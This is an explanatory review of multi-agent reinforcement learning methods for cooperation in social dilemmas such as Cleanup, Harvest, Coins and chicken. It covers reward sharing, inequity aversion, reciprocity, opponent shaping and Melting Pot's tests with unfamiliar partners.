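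In Harvest, total reward rose abruptly, averaging 208 at s = 0.46, 295 at 0.33 and 540 at 0.29. In Cleanup it rose more gradually, from 3,646 at 0.33 to 4,173 at 0.29 and 4,613 at 0.25, and the boundary is less certain. The team rejected 0.29 because its p-value was 0.06 and the cut-off was 0.1. With the more usual cut-off of 0.05, the Cleanup estimate would have matched the Harvest one.

Recordings of one Cleanup group show that, before reward sharing, three selfish agents cleaned the river at the start of the episode, left when apples appeared, and came back only when apples stopped growing. Under reward sharing, one of them became a full-time cleaner. It picked no apples, and its only reward was its share of what the others earned.

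In separate validation runs, agents trained at s*, sharing only as much reward as necessary, did better in both worlds than agents trained on a fully shared reward. The team's explanation is similar to the one Guo and colleagues gave for Cleanup in *SocialJax*, that full sharing makes it harder to learn which actions helped. When seven agents share everything, an agent's own apple makes up only a seventh of its reward signal. This leads to the lazy agent problem, in which an agent that does nothing receives as much reward as the rest.

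Even at their best, with a fully shared reward, the Harvest groups of seven agents collected fewer apples than one agent alone on the map. They would all have earned more if one had followed the lone agent's policy while the other six stood in an empty corner. Reward sharing had removed the incentive to overharvest, but the agents still couldn't coordinate.

The most surprising result is that sharing slightly reduced the total reward in the mushroom environment. If only immediate rewards count, an agent prefers a blue mushroom to a red one once s falls below 3/7, so some sharing should have helped. The team also compared two kinds of selfish policy, one trained by adding players gradually and the other trained with all five from the start. The group's total was highest with four of the first kind and one of the second, which violates the team's condition that an extra cooperator must always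 raise the total.

The explanation is that green mushrooms grow back, so an agent that eats them benefits later when others eat the new ones. The team concludes that eating green is the best strategy even for a selfish agent, but the benefit comes so late that PPO agents trained with five players from the start missed it and ate almost only red. Adding players gradually helped because a green mushroom's reward of 2 is divided among everyone present, so an agent alone on the map gets all of it. Selfish agents that eat only red in this world may therefore be failing to learn their best strategy rather than facing a conflict of interest. The Schelling diagram in *SocialJax* did show a dilemma, but mushrooms take longer to digest in its version of the game, and its cooperators had trained on a shared reward.

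### Penalising unequal rewards

Reward mixing makes an agent value other players' rewards however much it earns itself. Inequity aversion makes it dislike differences. Hughes and colleagues took the formula from behavioural economics. If player i earns rᵢ in a group of N, its utility is

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other players j. The α term is a penalty for earning less than others, and the β term is a penalty for earning more.

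In a two-player matrix game, the β term lowers T by β(T − S), which reduces greed, but the α term lowers S by α(T − S), which increases fear. With α = 0 and β = 0.3, the canonical prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt with R = 3, S = 0, T = 2.8 and P = 1, so the players still have to coordinate.

Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In the canonical prisoner's dilemma, these values would reduce greed only slightly, from 1 to 0.8, and would raise fear from 1 to 21. The matrix game is misleading here because its players cannot punish each other. In the team's versions of Cleanup and Harvest, agents can fine one another with a beam. An agent that dislikes being behind can narrow the gap by fining whoever is ahead, which makes defecting less profitable.

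On a grid, players also receive rewards at different moments, so comparing them step by step would make little sense. Each agent instead compares running totals that fade over time. A player's total e is updated at every step by

e ← γλe + r,

where r is the latest reward, γ is the discount factor and λ sets how fast old rewards fade. Every agent can see everyone's total.

The team trained groups of five, and the two penalties suited different worlds:

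| Penalty | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| For earning more than others (β) | more cleaning and a higher total | small improvement when all five agents had it |
| For earning less than others (α) | no improvement in cooperation | large improvement, even when only one agent had it |

In Cleanup, an agent that picks apples while others clean gets ahead of them, and the β penalty gives it an immediate reason to stop. However, enough agents must have the penalty, because if only a few hold back, they leave more apples for the rest. In Harvest, a single agent with the α penalty can fine those who harvest too fast, so even a small minority can change what the selfish majority learns.

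Inequity aversion also shortens the delay between a harmful action and its penalty, which makes these worlds easier to learn. Stripping a patch of apples immediately creates a gap in rewards between agents, so the penalty comes soon after the action. A shared reward would fall only much later, when the apples ran out.

### Combining altruism with fairness

An agent that dislikes inequality may be satisfied when everyone earns equally little. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine a concern for the other player's reward with a concern for equality. For two players with non-negative rewards, an agent's utility is

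[a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The weight a determines how selfish the agent is. At ρ = 1 the formula is ordinary reward mixing, and lower values of ρ penalise inequality more. With a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, the settings for Cleanup, two rewards of 10 give a utility of 10. If the agent gets 20 and its partner nothing, its utility is 0.05, compared with 6 under ordinary mixing. The team applied the formula to the future returns of both players instead of their past rewards.

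The team trained pairs of agents in a Cleanup world where the cleaning beam failed half the time, and ran ten trials of each method. In the two equality columns, 1 means perfectly equal and 0 means that one agent got all the reward or did all the cleaning.

| What agents learned from | Total reward per step | Equality of reward | Equality of cleaning | Trials in which both cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
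| Own reward | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Average of both rewards | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 9 of 10 |

In the second row, one agent free-rides without a selfish motive. Both agents learned from the same average, so neither could gain at the other's expense, yet one did all the cleaning and the other picked almost all the apples. Because the beam was so unreliable, one cleaner wasn't enough. A second would have raised both agents' rewards by producing more apples, but the agents never learned this. The fairness term probably helped by giving them a more direct reason to share the work.

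When the beam worked normally, both agents cleaned in only 6 of 10 trials, so the advantage depends partly on how much the task requires two cleaners. In Harvest, the combined method earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for the average reward and 0.43 for inequity aversion, but these figures come from a single random seed. Fairness added little in Harvest, and changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference in groups of five.

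Wei and colleagues gave every agent in a group the same preferences, and they note that their agents tend not to punish free riders. A selfish partner could probably exploit these agents, much as a selfish player exploits a lone cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma.

### When players are not alike

Methods based on fairness, such as inequity aversion, treat a gap in rewards as a sign that somebody is defecting. Demir and colleagues show that this fails when players differ. In their example, two prisoners face a prisoner's dilemma, but one has an earlier conviction that adds five years to every sentence:

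| Outcome | First prisoner | Prisoner with a conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 | −6 |
| Only the first cooperates | −3 | −5 |
| Only the second cooperates | 0 | −8 |
| Both defect | −2 | −7 |

When both prisoners cooperate, their sentences differ by five years. If only the convicted prisoner defects, the difference falls to two years. A penalty of α per year of difference therefore raises this prisoner's greed from 1 to 1 + 3α, so a method meant to encourage cooperation makes defection more rewarding.

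The team's main remedy is to rescale each agent's reward so that 0 is the lowest it has received so far in the episode and 1 is the highest. In the example, mutual cooperation then scores 0.67 for both prisoners, and the false gap disappears. The team also lets the designer give more influential agents a stronger social term. Agents share reward information only with those they can see, so they don't need constant access to everyone's rewards.

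They tested this in a ten-player Harvest where five agents earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners fell so far behind that they stopped moving. Under social value orientation, which penalises departures from a target ratio of rewards, the low earners aimed their beams specifically at the high earners, since removing them from the game narrowed the gap. When rewards were adjusted to each agent's range, both groups cooperated more and the low earners stopped targeting the high earners.

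Because the adjustment relies on experience, an agent that has had only poor results scores 1 whenever it matches the best of them, and wrongly appears to be doing well. The designer also has to decide which agents count as more influential, because the method doesn't learn those weights.

### Rewards and penalties between agents

In peer incentivisation, agents reward or penalise one another while they play. The size of these incentives has to suit the game's own rewards. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with MATE, an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x. In a prisoner's dilemma, MATE makes cooperation worthwhile only if x is at least as large as both P − S and (T − R)/3. With the canonical payoffs, a token value of 1 is enough. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the dilemma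 unchanged but raises the required token value to 10.

Their own method, DRIVE, replaces the fixed token with a difference between rewards:

1. An agent whose latest step went at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own recent average and sends back the difference.
3. The sender adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has sent.

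Suppose a defector earns 4 against a cooperator whose average is 0, and only the defector sends its reward. The cooperator replies with −4, so the defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 4. This in effect swaps their payoffs, as mixing with w = 1 would. If two cooperators have each been earning 3, they send differences of 0 and their rewards don't change. The differences scale with the payoffs, so nobody has to choose a new token if all payoffs grow tenfold.

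In the team's illustration, DRIVE maintained cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma at both the original and a larger scale. LIO, a method that learns its incentives, maintained it only at the original scale, and inequity aversion failed at both. The team's theoretical analysis shows that DRIVE makes cooperation the better choice for each agent, but it doesn't guarantee that agents will learn to cooperate.

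The analysis also assumes that the reward scale changes in the same way for every agent. DRIVE compares raw rewards, so the two prisoners with unequal sentences would trigger an adjustment even when both cooperated. The procedure depends on every agent following it. Each agent adjusts its own reward, so a defector without DRIVE would keep learning from its full reward.

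## Repeated play, reciprocity and shaping the other learner

A player can change its partner's incentives without changing anyone's rewards, by making its behaviour depend on what the partner did before. Suppose that, in the canonical prisoner's dilemma, an agent is more likely to cooperate after its partner has cooperated than after its partner has defected, and let d be the difference between the two probabilities. The partner earns 3 more when the agent cooperates than when it defects, regardless of the partner's own action. By cooperating now, the partner gives up 1 and adds 3d to its expected reward in the next round, which is worth 3γd now, where γ is the discount factor. If the agent ignores the past, d is 0 and cooperating only reduces the partner's reward. If the agent plays tit-for-tat, d is 1 and the partner gains by cooperating whenever γ is above 1/3.

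### How much punishment cooperation needs

The threat of permanent defection, which game theorists call "grim trigger", can sustain cooperation in the canonical prisoner's dilemma at discount factors of 1/3 or more, because a defector gains 1 once and then loses 2 in every later round. Milder responses can work too, but the discount factor they need depends on the temptation payoff T. The table compares the canonical game with Melting Pot's version, where T is 5 and the other payoffs are the same.

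| Response to a defection | Discount factor needed, T = 4 | Discount factor needed, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Defect forever (grim trigger) | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Copy the partner's last move (tit-for-tat) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Both defect for two rounds, then cooperate | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Both defect for one round, then cooperate | 0.50 | never enough |

In the canonical game, punishing a defector for two rounds deters defection almost as well as punishing forever, and it keeps a single mistake from ruining the rest of the game.

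Two players who are both hunting stag need no threat of punishment to keep cooperating, because a player who switches to hare already earns less. Repetition helps a pair that is stuck on hare. If the partner copies the player's last move, a player who starts hunting stag loses 1 in the first round and gains 3 in every later one, compared with staying on hare. Switching is worthwhile when γ is at least 1/4. In the one-shot game, the player would hunt stag only if it expected its partner to do so with probability at least 1/2.

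In chicken, a threat to crash forever would deter a driver from exploiting a partner who yields, but it isn't credible, because a driver facing a partner who never yields earns 1 by yielding and 0 by crashing. A credible punishment is to make the offender yield from then on, which lowers the offender's payoff by 2 per round and sustains mutual yielding if γ is at least 1/3. Repetition also makes bullying possible. At γ = 0.9, a driver who would otherwise always yield would still come out ahead after 13 crashes if its partner then always yielded. Its partner has the same incentive to refuse to yield.

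### Tit-for-tat in the Coins game

On a grid, an agent has to infer defection from movement, and a single step can be ambiguous. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) addresses this problem with a world called Coins. Two players, each with its own colour, move on a 5 × 5 board where coins of both colours appear. A player earns 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Their combined score is highest when each player takes only coins of its own colour.

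Agents trained on their own rewards learned to take every coin, while agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards learned to take only matching ones. When the researchers played the two kinds of policy against each other, the average totals were R = 68, S = −56, T = 109 and P = 2. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with greed of 41 and fear of 58.

Lerer and Peysakhovich then built an agent that switches between the two policies within a single game:

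1. It starts with the cooperative policy.
2. When the partner's action differs from what the cooperative policy would have done, the agent simulates the game from both actions and estimates how much the partner gains by the difference.
3. It adds these gains to a running total.
4. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for k steps. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than it gained.
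5. It then clears the total and cooperates again.

A grim-trigger agent, built for comparison, reacts to actions instead of gains and defects forever once its partner makes any move other than the one the cooperative policy would make.

| Agent's strategy | Partner's total if it cooperates | Partner's total if it defects | Agent's total against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | 109 | 68 |
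| Always defect | −56 | 2 | 2 |
| Switch according to the partner's gains | 65 | 32 | 63 |
| Grim trigger based on actions | −56 | 3 | 2 |

The switching agent reverses the partner's incentive without changing what the coins are worth. The action-based grim trigger fails because a cooperative partner can reach the same coin by several routes, and one unexpected step sets off permanent defection. An agent that judges by gains avoids this because a harmless detour adds nothing to the total. Against a partner who always defects, however, the switching agent earned −14, compared with 2 for defecting throughout, because it gives the partner another chance after every punishment.

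The switching agent also taught a selfish newcomer to cooperate in Coins when Lerer and Peysakhovich held its strategy fixed and trained the newcomer against it. Newcomers paired with pure cooperators or pure defectors learned to take every coin. Lerer and Peysakhovich couldn't repeat this in their second game, a version of Pong in which conceding a point reduces a player's reward by 2, because training was unstable.

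To use the method, an agent must be able to simulate the game, know what its partner is rewarded for and have trained policies for both players. The researchers also assume that there is only one way to share the gains from cooperation. Melting Pot's chicken violates this assumption because the two players have to settle who yields first.

### Responding to degrees of cooperation

An agent that has only a cooperative policy and a defecting policy can't respond proportionately to a slightly aggressive partner. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, therefore trained one policy of each kind and blended them. The agent's probability of choosing each action is a weighted average of the two policies' probabilities, with weight w on the cooperator and 1 − w on the defector. A policy with a higher w is more cooperative, but a policy at 0.6 is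 not necessarily twice as cooperative as one at 0.3.

A separate neural network estimates the partner's weight from a recent stretch of play (50 steps in the team's version of Gathering). The team trained it only on full cooperators and full defectors, yet its estimates rose almost linearly with the true weight. The agent then adopts the estimated weight plus a small bonus. When two such agents meet, each agent's bonus raises the other's next estimate, so the pair can move from mutual defection to full cooperation at little risk.

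Pairs reached full cooperation in Gathering and in a simpler fruit-collecting game, even when both started as defectors. Reaching it took longer in Gathering, where beam use is the main evidence of defection and both agents have to stop firing before either looks cooperative. Against partners that alternated between cooperation and defection, the agent earned more than a constant cooperator would have. Its estimates became less accurate when the partner switched quickly, because the partner could change again before the agent had adjusted.

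### Reciprocity without seeing the partner's rewards

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, drop the requirement that an agent know its partner's rewards. Their agent learns to predict how the partner will respond to each of its possible actions. It then estimates the partner's interests by looking up its own Q-values with the roles reversed:

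- cooperative value = own value + α × value with the roles reversed
- defecting value = own value − α × value with the roles reversed

The team used the canonical prisoner's dilemma. With α = 1 and perfect predictions, the one-round cooperative value is the sum of the two players' rewards, which is 6 for mutual cooperation and 4 if one player defects. The defecting value is the difference between the two rewards, so the defecting policy maximizes the agent's lead over its partner rather than its own reward. As in Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, the agent keeps a running total of its partner's disappointing moves, defects for a fixed number of steps when the total gets too high, and then returns to cooperation.

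Two PPO learners settled on mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and mutual foraging in the stag hunt. The stag hunt is demanding because hunting alone carries a penalty of 1 and foraging is risk-dominant. The team replaced one of the PPO learners with its own agent. PPO is also the algorithm that failed in several versions of Yasir and colleagues' stag hunt.

| Pair | Prisoner's dilemma, combined reward | Stag hunt, combined reward |
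|---|---|---|
| Two PPO learners | 2 | 4 |
| PPO and an agent that always uses its cooperative policy | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| PPO and an agent that switches, both learning | 5.99 | 7.98 |
| Best possible | 6 | 8 |

In the second row, the partner appears to cooperate much more often in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative agent earned 0.7 and its partner 3.7, which fits a partner that cooperates in about 23% of rounds. In the stag hunt they earned 2.9 and 3.8, which fits a partner that hunts stag in about 78%. Unconditional cooperation is therefore enough to get the partner to cooperate in most rounds of the stag hunt, where the partner gains by joining in. In the prisoner's dilemma, almost all the improvement in the partner's behaviour comes from the threat.

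Reciprocity helped less on a grid. In CleanUp-Lite, a two-player relative of Cleanup on a 4 × 5 map, two PPO learners earned a combined 14, a PPO learner and the always-cooperative agent earned 18, and a PPO learner and the switching agent earned 16. These averages come from five runs and vary by up to 5 either way, so the order is uncertain. The switching agent hit its partner with a disabling beam about four times as often as in cooperative self-play. Its partner cleaned somewhat more, but a disabled partner can't clean, so punishment also prevents some of the cleaning it is meant to encourage.

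The agent still needs to see the whole state and the partner's actions, and the method covers only two players with similar roles. The formula for the tested version also averages over the partner's policy, so it isn't clear how strictly the experiments kept that policy hidden.

### Learning to change what the partner learns

Researchers designed the rule that the switching agents follow. Agents given memory often fail to learn such a rule themselves. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of policy-gradient learners that could remember the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the pairs cooperated reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation the better action anyway. Ding and colleagues' Q-learners had the same one-round memory and did learn a punishing rule in a mild dilemma, so the learning algorithm matters as well as the memory.

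Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, changed the algorithm. An agent using their method, LOLA, asks how well it will do after its partner's next learning step, and takes into account that its own policy affects that step. This is called opponent shaping. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two policies' parameters and V₁ and V₂ the players' expected returns, the agent changes θ₁ by

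δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the update an independent learner would use, with step size δ. The second term multiplies how much the agent gains if the partner's policy changes by how the agent's own policy alters the direction in which the partner learns. The partner's assumed step size is η.

The one-shot games show what the second term does. Let each policy be a single probability of cooperating, p for the agent.

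| Game | Agent's gain as the partner cooperates more | Effect of the agent's cooperation on the partner's incentive to cooperate | Direction of the shaping term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 2 + 2p | +2 | towards cooperating |
| Chicken | 4 − 2p | −2 | towards defecting |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | none |

In the stag hunt, shaping can lead a pair to hunt together when they would otherwise forage. Two independent learners that both start at a hunting probability of 0.4, with δ = 0.1, reach mutual foraging in nine steps. If one of them uses LOLA with η = 0.1, it raises its own hunting probability despite the immediate loss. Its partner's probability falls to 0.36 and then recovers, and by step 16 both always hunt.

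The zero for the prisoner's dilemma means that an agent can't shape its partner in a one-shot game, since the partner's incentive to defect is the same however the agent plays. With memory, the agent can make its next move depend on the partner's last one, which changes that incentive. Foerster and colleagues gave each agent five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Mutual cooperation earned −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Two independent learners averaged −1.98, while two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and had policies that matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time.

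A LOLA agent paired with an independent learner earned more than its partner (−1.28 versus −1.54), and both did better than in mutual defection. An agent earned more by using LOLA than by learning independently, whichever kind of partner it had.

The team also tested LOLA in the Coins game. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. These LOLA agents had access to their partner's parameters, and when they had to estimate them from behaviour, the share fell to about 60%. LOLA's results can also depend on how a policy is parameterised, and *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) presents a variant designed to remove this dependence.

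### Treating the partner's learning as an environment

LOLA anticipates one learning step by its partner, while some later methods treat the partner's whole course of learning as the environment. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) divide training into trials of many episodes. The partner, an independent learner, updates its policy after every episode. The shaping agent updates only after each trial and maximises its total reward over the trial. It can therefore be worthwhile to earn little in early episodes if this teaches the partner behaviour that raises the shaping agent's later reward.

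Their method, Shaper, has a memory that lasts for the whole trial, so it can track both what the partner does within an episode and how the partner changes between episodes. They compared it with two earlier methods: M-FOS, which splits this memory between two networks, and the Good Shepherd, which has almost none. In each cell below, the first number is the shaping agent's reward and the second is its partner's.

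| Agent paired with an independent learner | Repeated prisoner's dilemma, per round | Prisoner's dilemma in the Matrix, per episode | Coins, per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 22.4, 21.5 | 4.6, −3.4 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 15.5, 23.9 | 3.1, 2.3 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 16.2, 24.4 | 5.4, −4.2 |
| Another independent learner | −2.0, −2.0 | 5.6, 5.6 | 0.5, 0.3 |

In the repeated matrix game, Shaper exploited its partner so thoroughly that the partner did worse than in mutual defection. In the grid version, where players collect resources that stand for cooperating and defecting, both players earned about four times as much as two independent learners. The difference seems to arise because a player on the grid can take away its partner's option to defect, which is impossible in a matrix game. Early in each trial, Shaper collected almost everything on the map, especially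 the defecting resources. Only cooperating resources remained for the partner, which earned some reward with them and learned to collect them in future.

The cooperation therefore didn't come from concern for the partner. In another test on the repeated matrix game, the partner stopped learning after two episodes, and Shaper then exploited the partner's now-fixed policy.

Khan and colleagues also argue that Coins is a poor test of shaping, for two reasons. First, a skilled agent can take every coin before a beginner reaches it, so the beginner never learns and the skilled agent appears to have shaped it. They recommend checking first that a beginner can learn against an experienced independent learner. Second, the board can reveal a past defection. If both agents and a coin are on the same square, the agents have almost certainly just raced for a coin there. An agent with no memory can use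 this clue to retaliate, which explains how the Good Shepherd did so well.

Lerer and Peysakhovich had claimed the opposite, that an agent without memory cannot maintain cooperation in Coins because the board contains no information about past behaviour. In Khan and colleagues' version of the game, a new coin appears on the step after a player takes one, while in the original an empty board has only a 10% chance of a new coin at each step, so the clue would be much rarer. The penalty also varies. With the usual loss of 2, two players who take every coin average zero, but with a loss of 3, as in a 3 × 3 version used in later work, they lose an average of half a point for each coin they collect.

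### Cheaper ways of shaping

The 3 × 3 version comes from Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, who reduce opponent shaping to a small change in an ordinary policy-gradient update. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the policy's average. In place of its own advantage A₁, the agent uses

A₁ + βγ × (discounted sum of its own past advantages) × A₂,

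where A₂ is the partner's advantage at the same step and β sets the strength of shaping. If recent play has gone better than expected for the agent, the formula favours actions that help the partner. If it has gone worse, the formula favours actions that hurt the partner. Suppose βγ is 0.5 and an action gives the partner an advantage of 1. After past advantages totalling 2, the action's own advantage rises by 1, and after a total of −2 it falls by 1. This resembles tit-for-tat, except that the agent responds to how well it has done and doesn't need to label any action as a defection.

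Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update has a similar form. Their agents learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and in Coins they cooperated with copies of themselves and resisted agents that always defected. The team also tested the method in Melting Pot's open version of Harvest, where five copies of the trained agent shared the map with two agents that overharvested. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a selfish reference agent scores 1, the copies averaged 1.63, against 0.94 for the best alternative. The team chose the best of ten training runs for this test, so a typical run may do worse.

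The method has two limits. During training, the agent needs its partner's rewards to estimate A₂, whereas Morri and colleagues' agent doesn't. The extra term also vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, which keeps good equilibria stable but prevents shaping from moving a pair that has already settled into permanent mutual defection.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, pursue the same goal without the higher-order derivatives that make LOLA computationally intensive. Their agents condition on long histories of observations, which contain evidence of how the partner has been learning. The paper also introduced CleanUp-Lite.

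Researchers have begun to apply opponent shaping to language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when models learned independently in several social dilemmas, their average rewards fell to the level of greedy play in every one. To correct this, the paper trains models with Advantage Alignment, which is meant to produce policies that cooperate and also resist exploitation.

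### Bullying in chicken

Foerster et al., Khan et al. and Morri et al. concentrated on other games, so LOLA's update rule is the best available guide to shaping in chicken. The agent gains when its partner yields, and the partner has more reason to yield when the agent doesn't. The shaping term therefore always pushes the agent towards driving straight.

Suppose a LOLA agent and an independent learner both start with a yielding probability of 1/2, with δ and η both 0.1. Two independent learners would stay at 1/2 and earn 2 each on average. The LOLA agent has stopped yielding by step 7, and its partner is always yielding by step 10. The LOLA agent then earns 4 and the partner earns 1. Their combined reward rises from 4 to 5, but the partner earns less than the 2 it would have averaged if neither had tried to shape the other.

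If both drivers use LOLA, each tries to make the other yield without accounting for the other doing the same. With η = 0.1, two identical agents settle at a yielding probability of 1/8 and an expected payoff of only 0.59 each, although any small difference between them would grow until one always yielded. With η = 0.2, two agents that start with yielding probabilities near 1/2 both stop yielding and crash in every round. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because LOLA agents treat their partners as naive learners and don't adapt to being shaped themselves.

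Reciprocity could lead to a better outcome in chicken, but only if the agent carries out its threats. Under Morri and colleagues' defecting value with α = 1, yielding to a driver who goes straight is worth 1 − 4 = −3, and crashing is worth 0. When punishing, the agent would therefore accept crashes that a selfish driver would avoid, which makes its threat believable. Because the agent returns to yielding after a fixed number of steps, a partner that learns could find that mutual yielding is better for it. Against a partner that never yields, the agent would keep crashing each time it punished.

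## Cooperation with unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can learn habits that work only with one another. In chicken, for example, one driver may learn to always yield and the other to never yield. The driver who never yields may then crash when paired with a stranger who has learned the same habit. A high reward in training therefore doesn't show that an agent can cooperate with new partners. Melting Pot tests this by pairing trained agents with partners they didn't train with.

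### How the test works

The version that Agapiou and colleagues describe has more than 50 substrates and more than 250 test scenarios. Each scenario combines a substrate with a background population, a set of agents that the designers trained in advance and reserve for testing. The procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers train a focal population on the substrate. They may use any method and train for as long as they like, but never with the background population.
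2. They stop the learning.
3. They place focal and background agents together on the same substrate.
4. They average the returns of the focal players. The background players' returns don't count towards this score.

The focal players already know the map and the rules, so the test isolates how well they cope with new partners. Background players are the majority in visitor mode, and focal players are the majority in resident mode. To explain why both modes matter, Leibo and colleagues give the example of a carmaker that doesn't know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The first version of Melting Pot also had a "universalization" mode, which fills every place with copies of one agent to show what would happen if everybody behaved the same way.

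The test draws focal agents at random and can draw the same one twice, so a fixed division of labour is risky. Suppose one of seven agents does all the cleaning in Cleanup, like the full-time cleaner that emerged in Willis and colleagues' experiment. If a scenario draws five focal players, there is a 46% chance that none of them is the cleaner. Agents do better if each can do whichever job the others neglect.

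The designers train background agents with special rewards for particular behaviours, such as collecting green resources. For more complicated partners, they combine several learned behaviours with a short script. One Cleanup agent, for example, cleans only while others are cleaning.

### The best response to each kind of partner

The two-player matrix games include partners that always collect one colour and partners that respond to what the focal agent does. A "grim reciprocator" plays grim trigger, so a defection makes it collect red from then on. This table shows the best response to each partner, with payoffs per encounter for pure strategies:

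| Partner | Chicken | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always green | red (5 instead of 3) | green (4 instead of 2) | red (5 instead of 3) |
| Always red | green (2 instead of 0) | red (2 instead of 0) | red (1 instead of 0) |
| Grim reciprocator | green | green | green |
| Tit-for-tat | alternate (3.5 instead of 3) | green (4) | green (3 instead of 2.5 for alternating) |

No single habit works against every partner, even within one game. An agent that has learned to play hawk against doves will do badly against a grim reciprocator, which plays hawk permanently once its partner has done so. Over 50 encounters in chicken with a grim reciprocator, an agent that always plays dove earns 150, while one that plays hawk once and dove thereafter earns 5 + 49 × 2 = 103.

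How much an agent gains from recognising its partner depends on the game. Suppose the partner is equally likely to always play green or always play red. In chicken, an agent that identifies its partner averages 3.5, while one that commits to either colour in advance averages 2.5. In the stag hunt, the averages are 3 and 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, identifying such a partner adds nothing. This fits Madhushani and colleagues' finding that a self-interested agent didn't adjust to its partners in that game.

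In the prisoner's dilemma, it helps to know whether a partner is an unconditional cooperator or a grim reciprocator, but the two behave identically until someone defects. With 50 encounters left, defecting throughout gains 100 against an unconditional cooperator (250 instead of 150) and loses 96 against a grim reciprocator (54 instead of 150). Defecting therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that the partner is unconditional exceeds about 49%. Agapiou and colleagues recommend starting with cooperation and retaliating if the partner defects.

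Some partners start by defecting and switch to tit-for-tat if the focal agent punishes them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the focal agent loses nothing by punishing such a partner, because defecting is already the best reply to defection. In chicken, it has to play hawk against hawk and earn 0, when it could have yielded and earned 2. If one such crash is enough to change the partner's behavior, the two can then take turns playing hawk and dove, which earns the focal agent an average of 3.5 per encounter instead of 2 and makes up for the crash after two encounters. But an agent that has learned only to answer hawk with dove will keep yielding and never discover this.

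Retaliation also works differently with eight players. Any two players meet too rarely for a threat to retaliate only against the defector to have much effect, but the grim reciprocators in the eight-player scenarios defect on everybody once one player has defected on them. Their next victims may be other grim reciprocators, who then start defecting too. One defection by a visitor could lead all seven background players to defect on everyone in as few as four rounds of encounters.

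In the mushroom world, the best diet depends on what the other players eat. A visitor among players who prefer green mushrooms can eat red ones whenever they are available and green ones otherwise. Among players who prefer red, it has to eat some green mushrooms to keep the map stocked. Agapiou and colleagues expect this visitor will probably still earn less than the defectors around it, because the defectors share the benefit of every green mushroom it eats.

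### When exploitation raises the score

The score leaves out the background players' rewards, so an agent can raise it in ways that reduce those rewards. The next table shows how rewards change when a lone visitor among unconditional cooperators switches from cooperating to defecting. It lists the payoffs from one encounter for the matrix games, and the immediate rewards when each of the five players eats one mushroom for the mushroom game.

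| Game | Visitor | Each partner | Everyone involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 → 5 | 3 → 2 | 6 → 7 |
| Stag hunt | 4 → 2 | 4 → 0 | 8 → 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 → 5 | 3 → 0 | 6 → 5 |
| Mushrooms (green → red) | 2 → 2.6 | 2 → 1.6 | 10 → 9 |

When a visitor exploits a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma or the mushroom world, the visitor's score rises while the group's total falls. In chicken both rise, although the partner still loses. Exploiting a cooperator lowers the visitor's own score only in the stag hunt. A high score can therefore reflect harmful behaviour in one game and useful behaviour in another. To detect the harm, Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring the background players' average return and, as a further check, how equal their returns are.

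Exploitation is less rewarding in resident mode because the focal players mostly meet one another. In one prisoner's dilemma scenario, seven focal players share the map with one unconditional cooperator. If players meet at random, the focal players average 1.57 per encounter when they all always defect and 3 when they all always cooperate. A selfish individual could still gain by defecting against the other focal players, but the score is an average over all seven.

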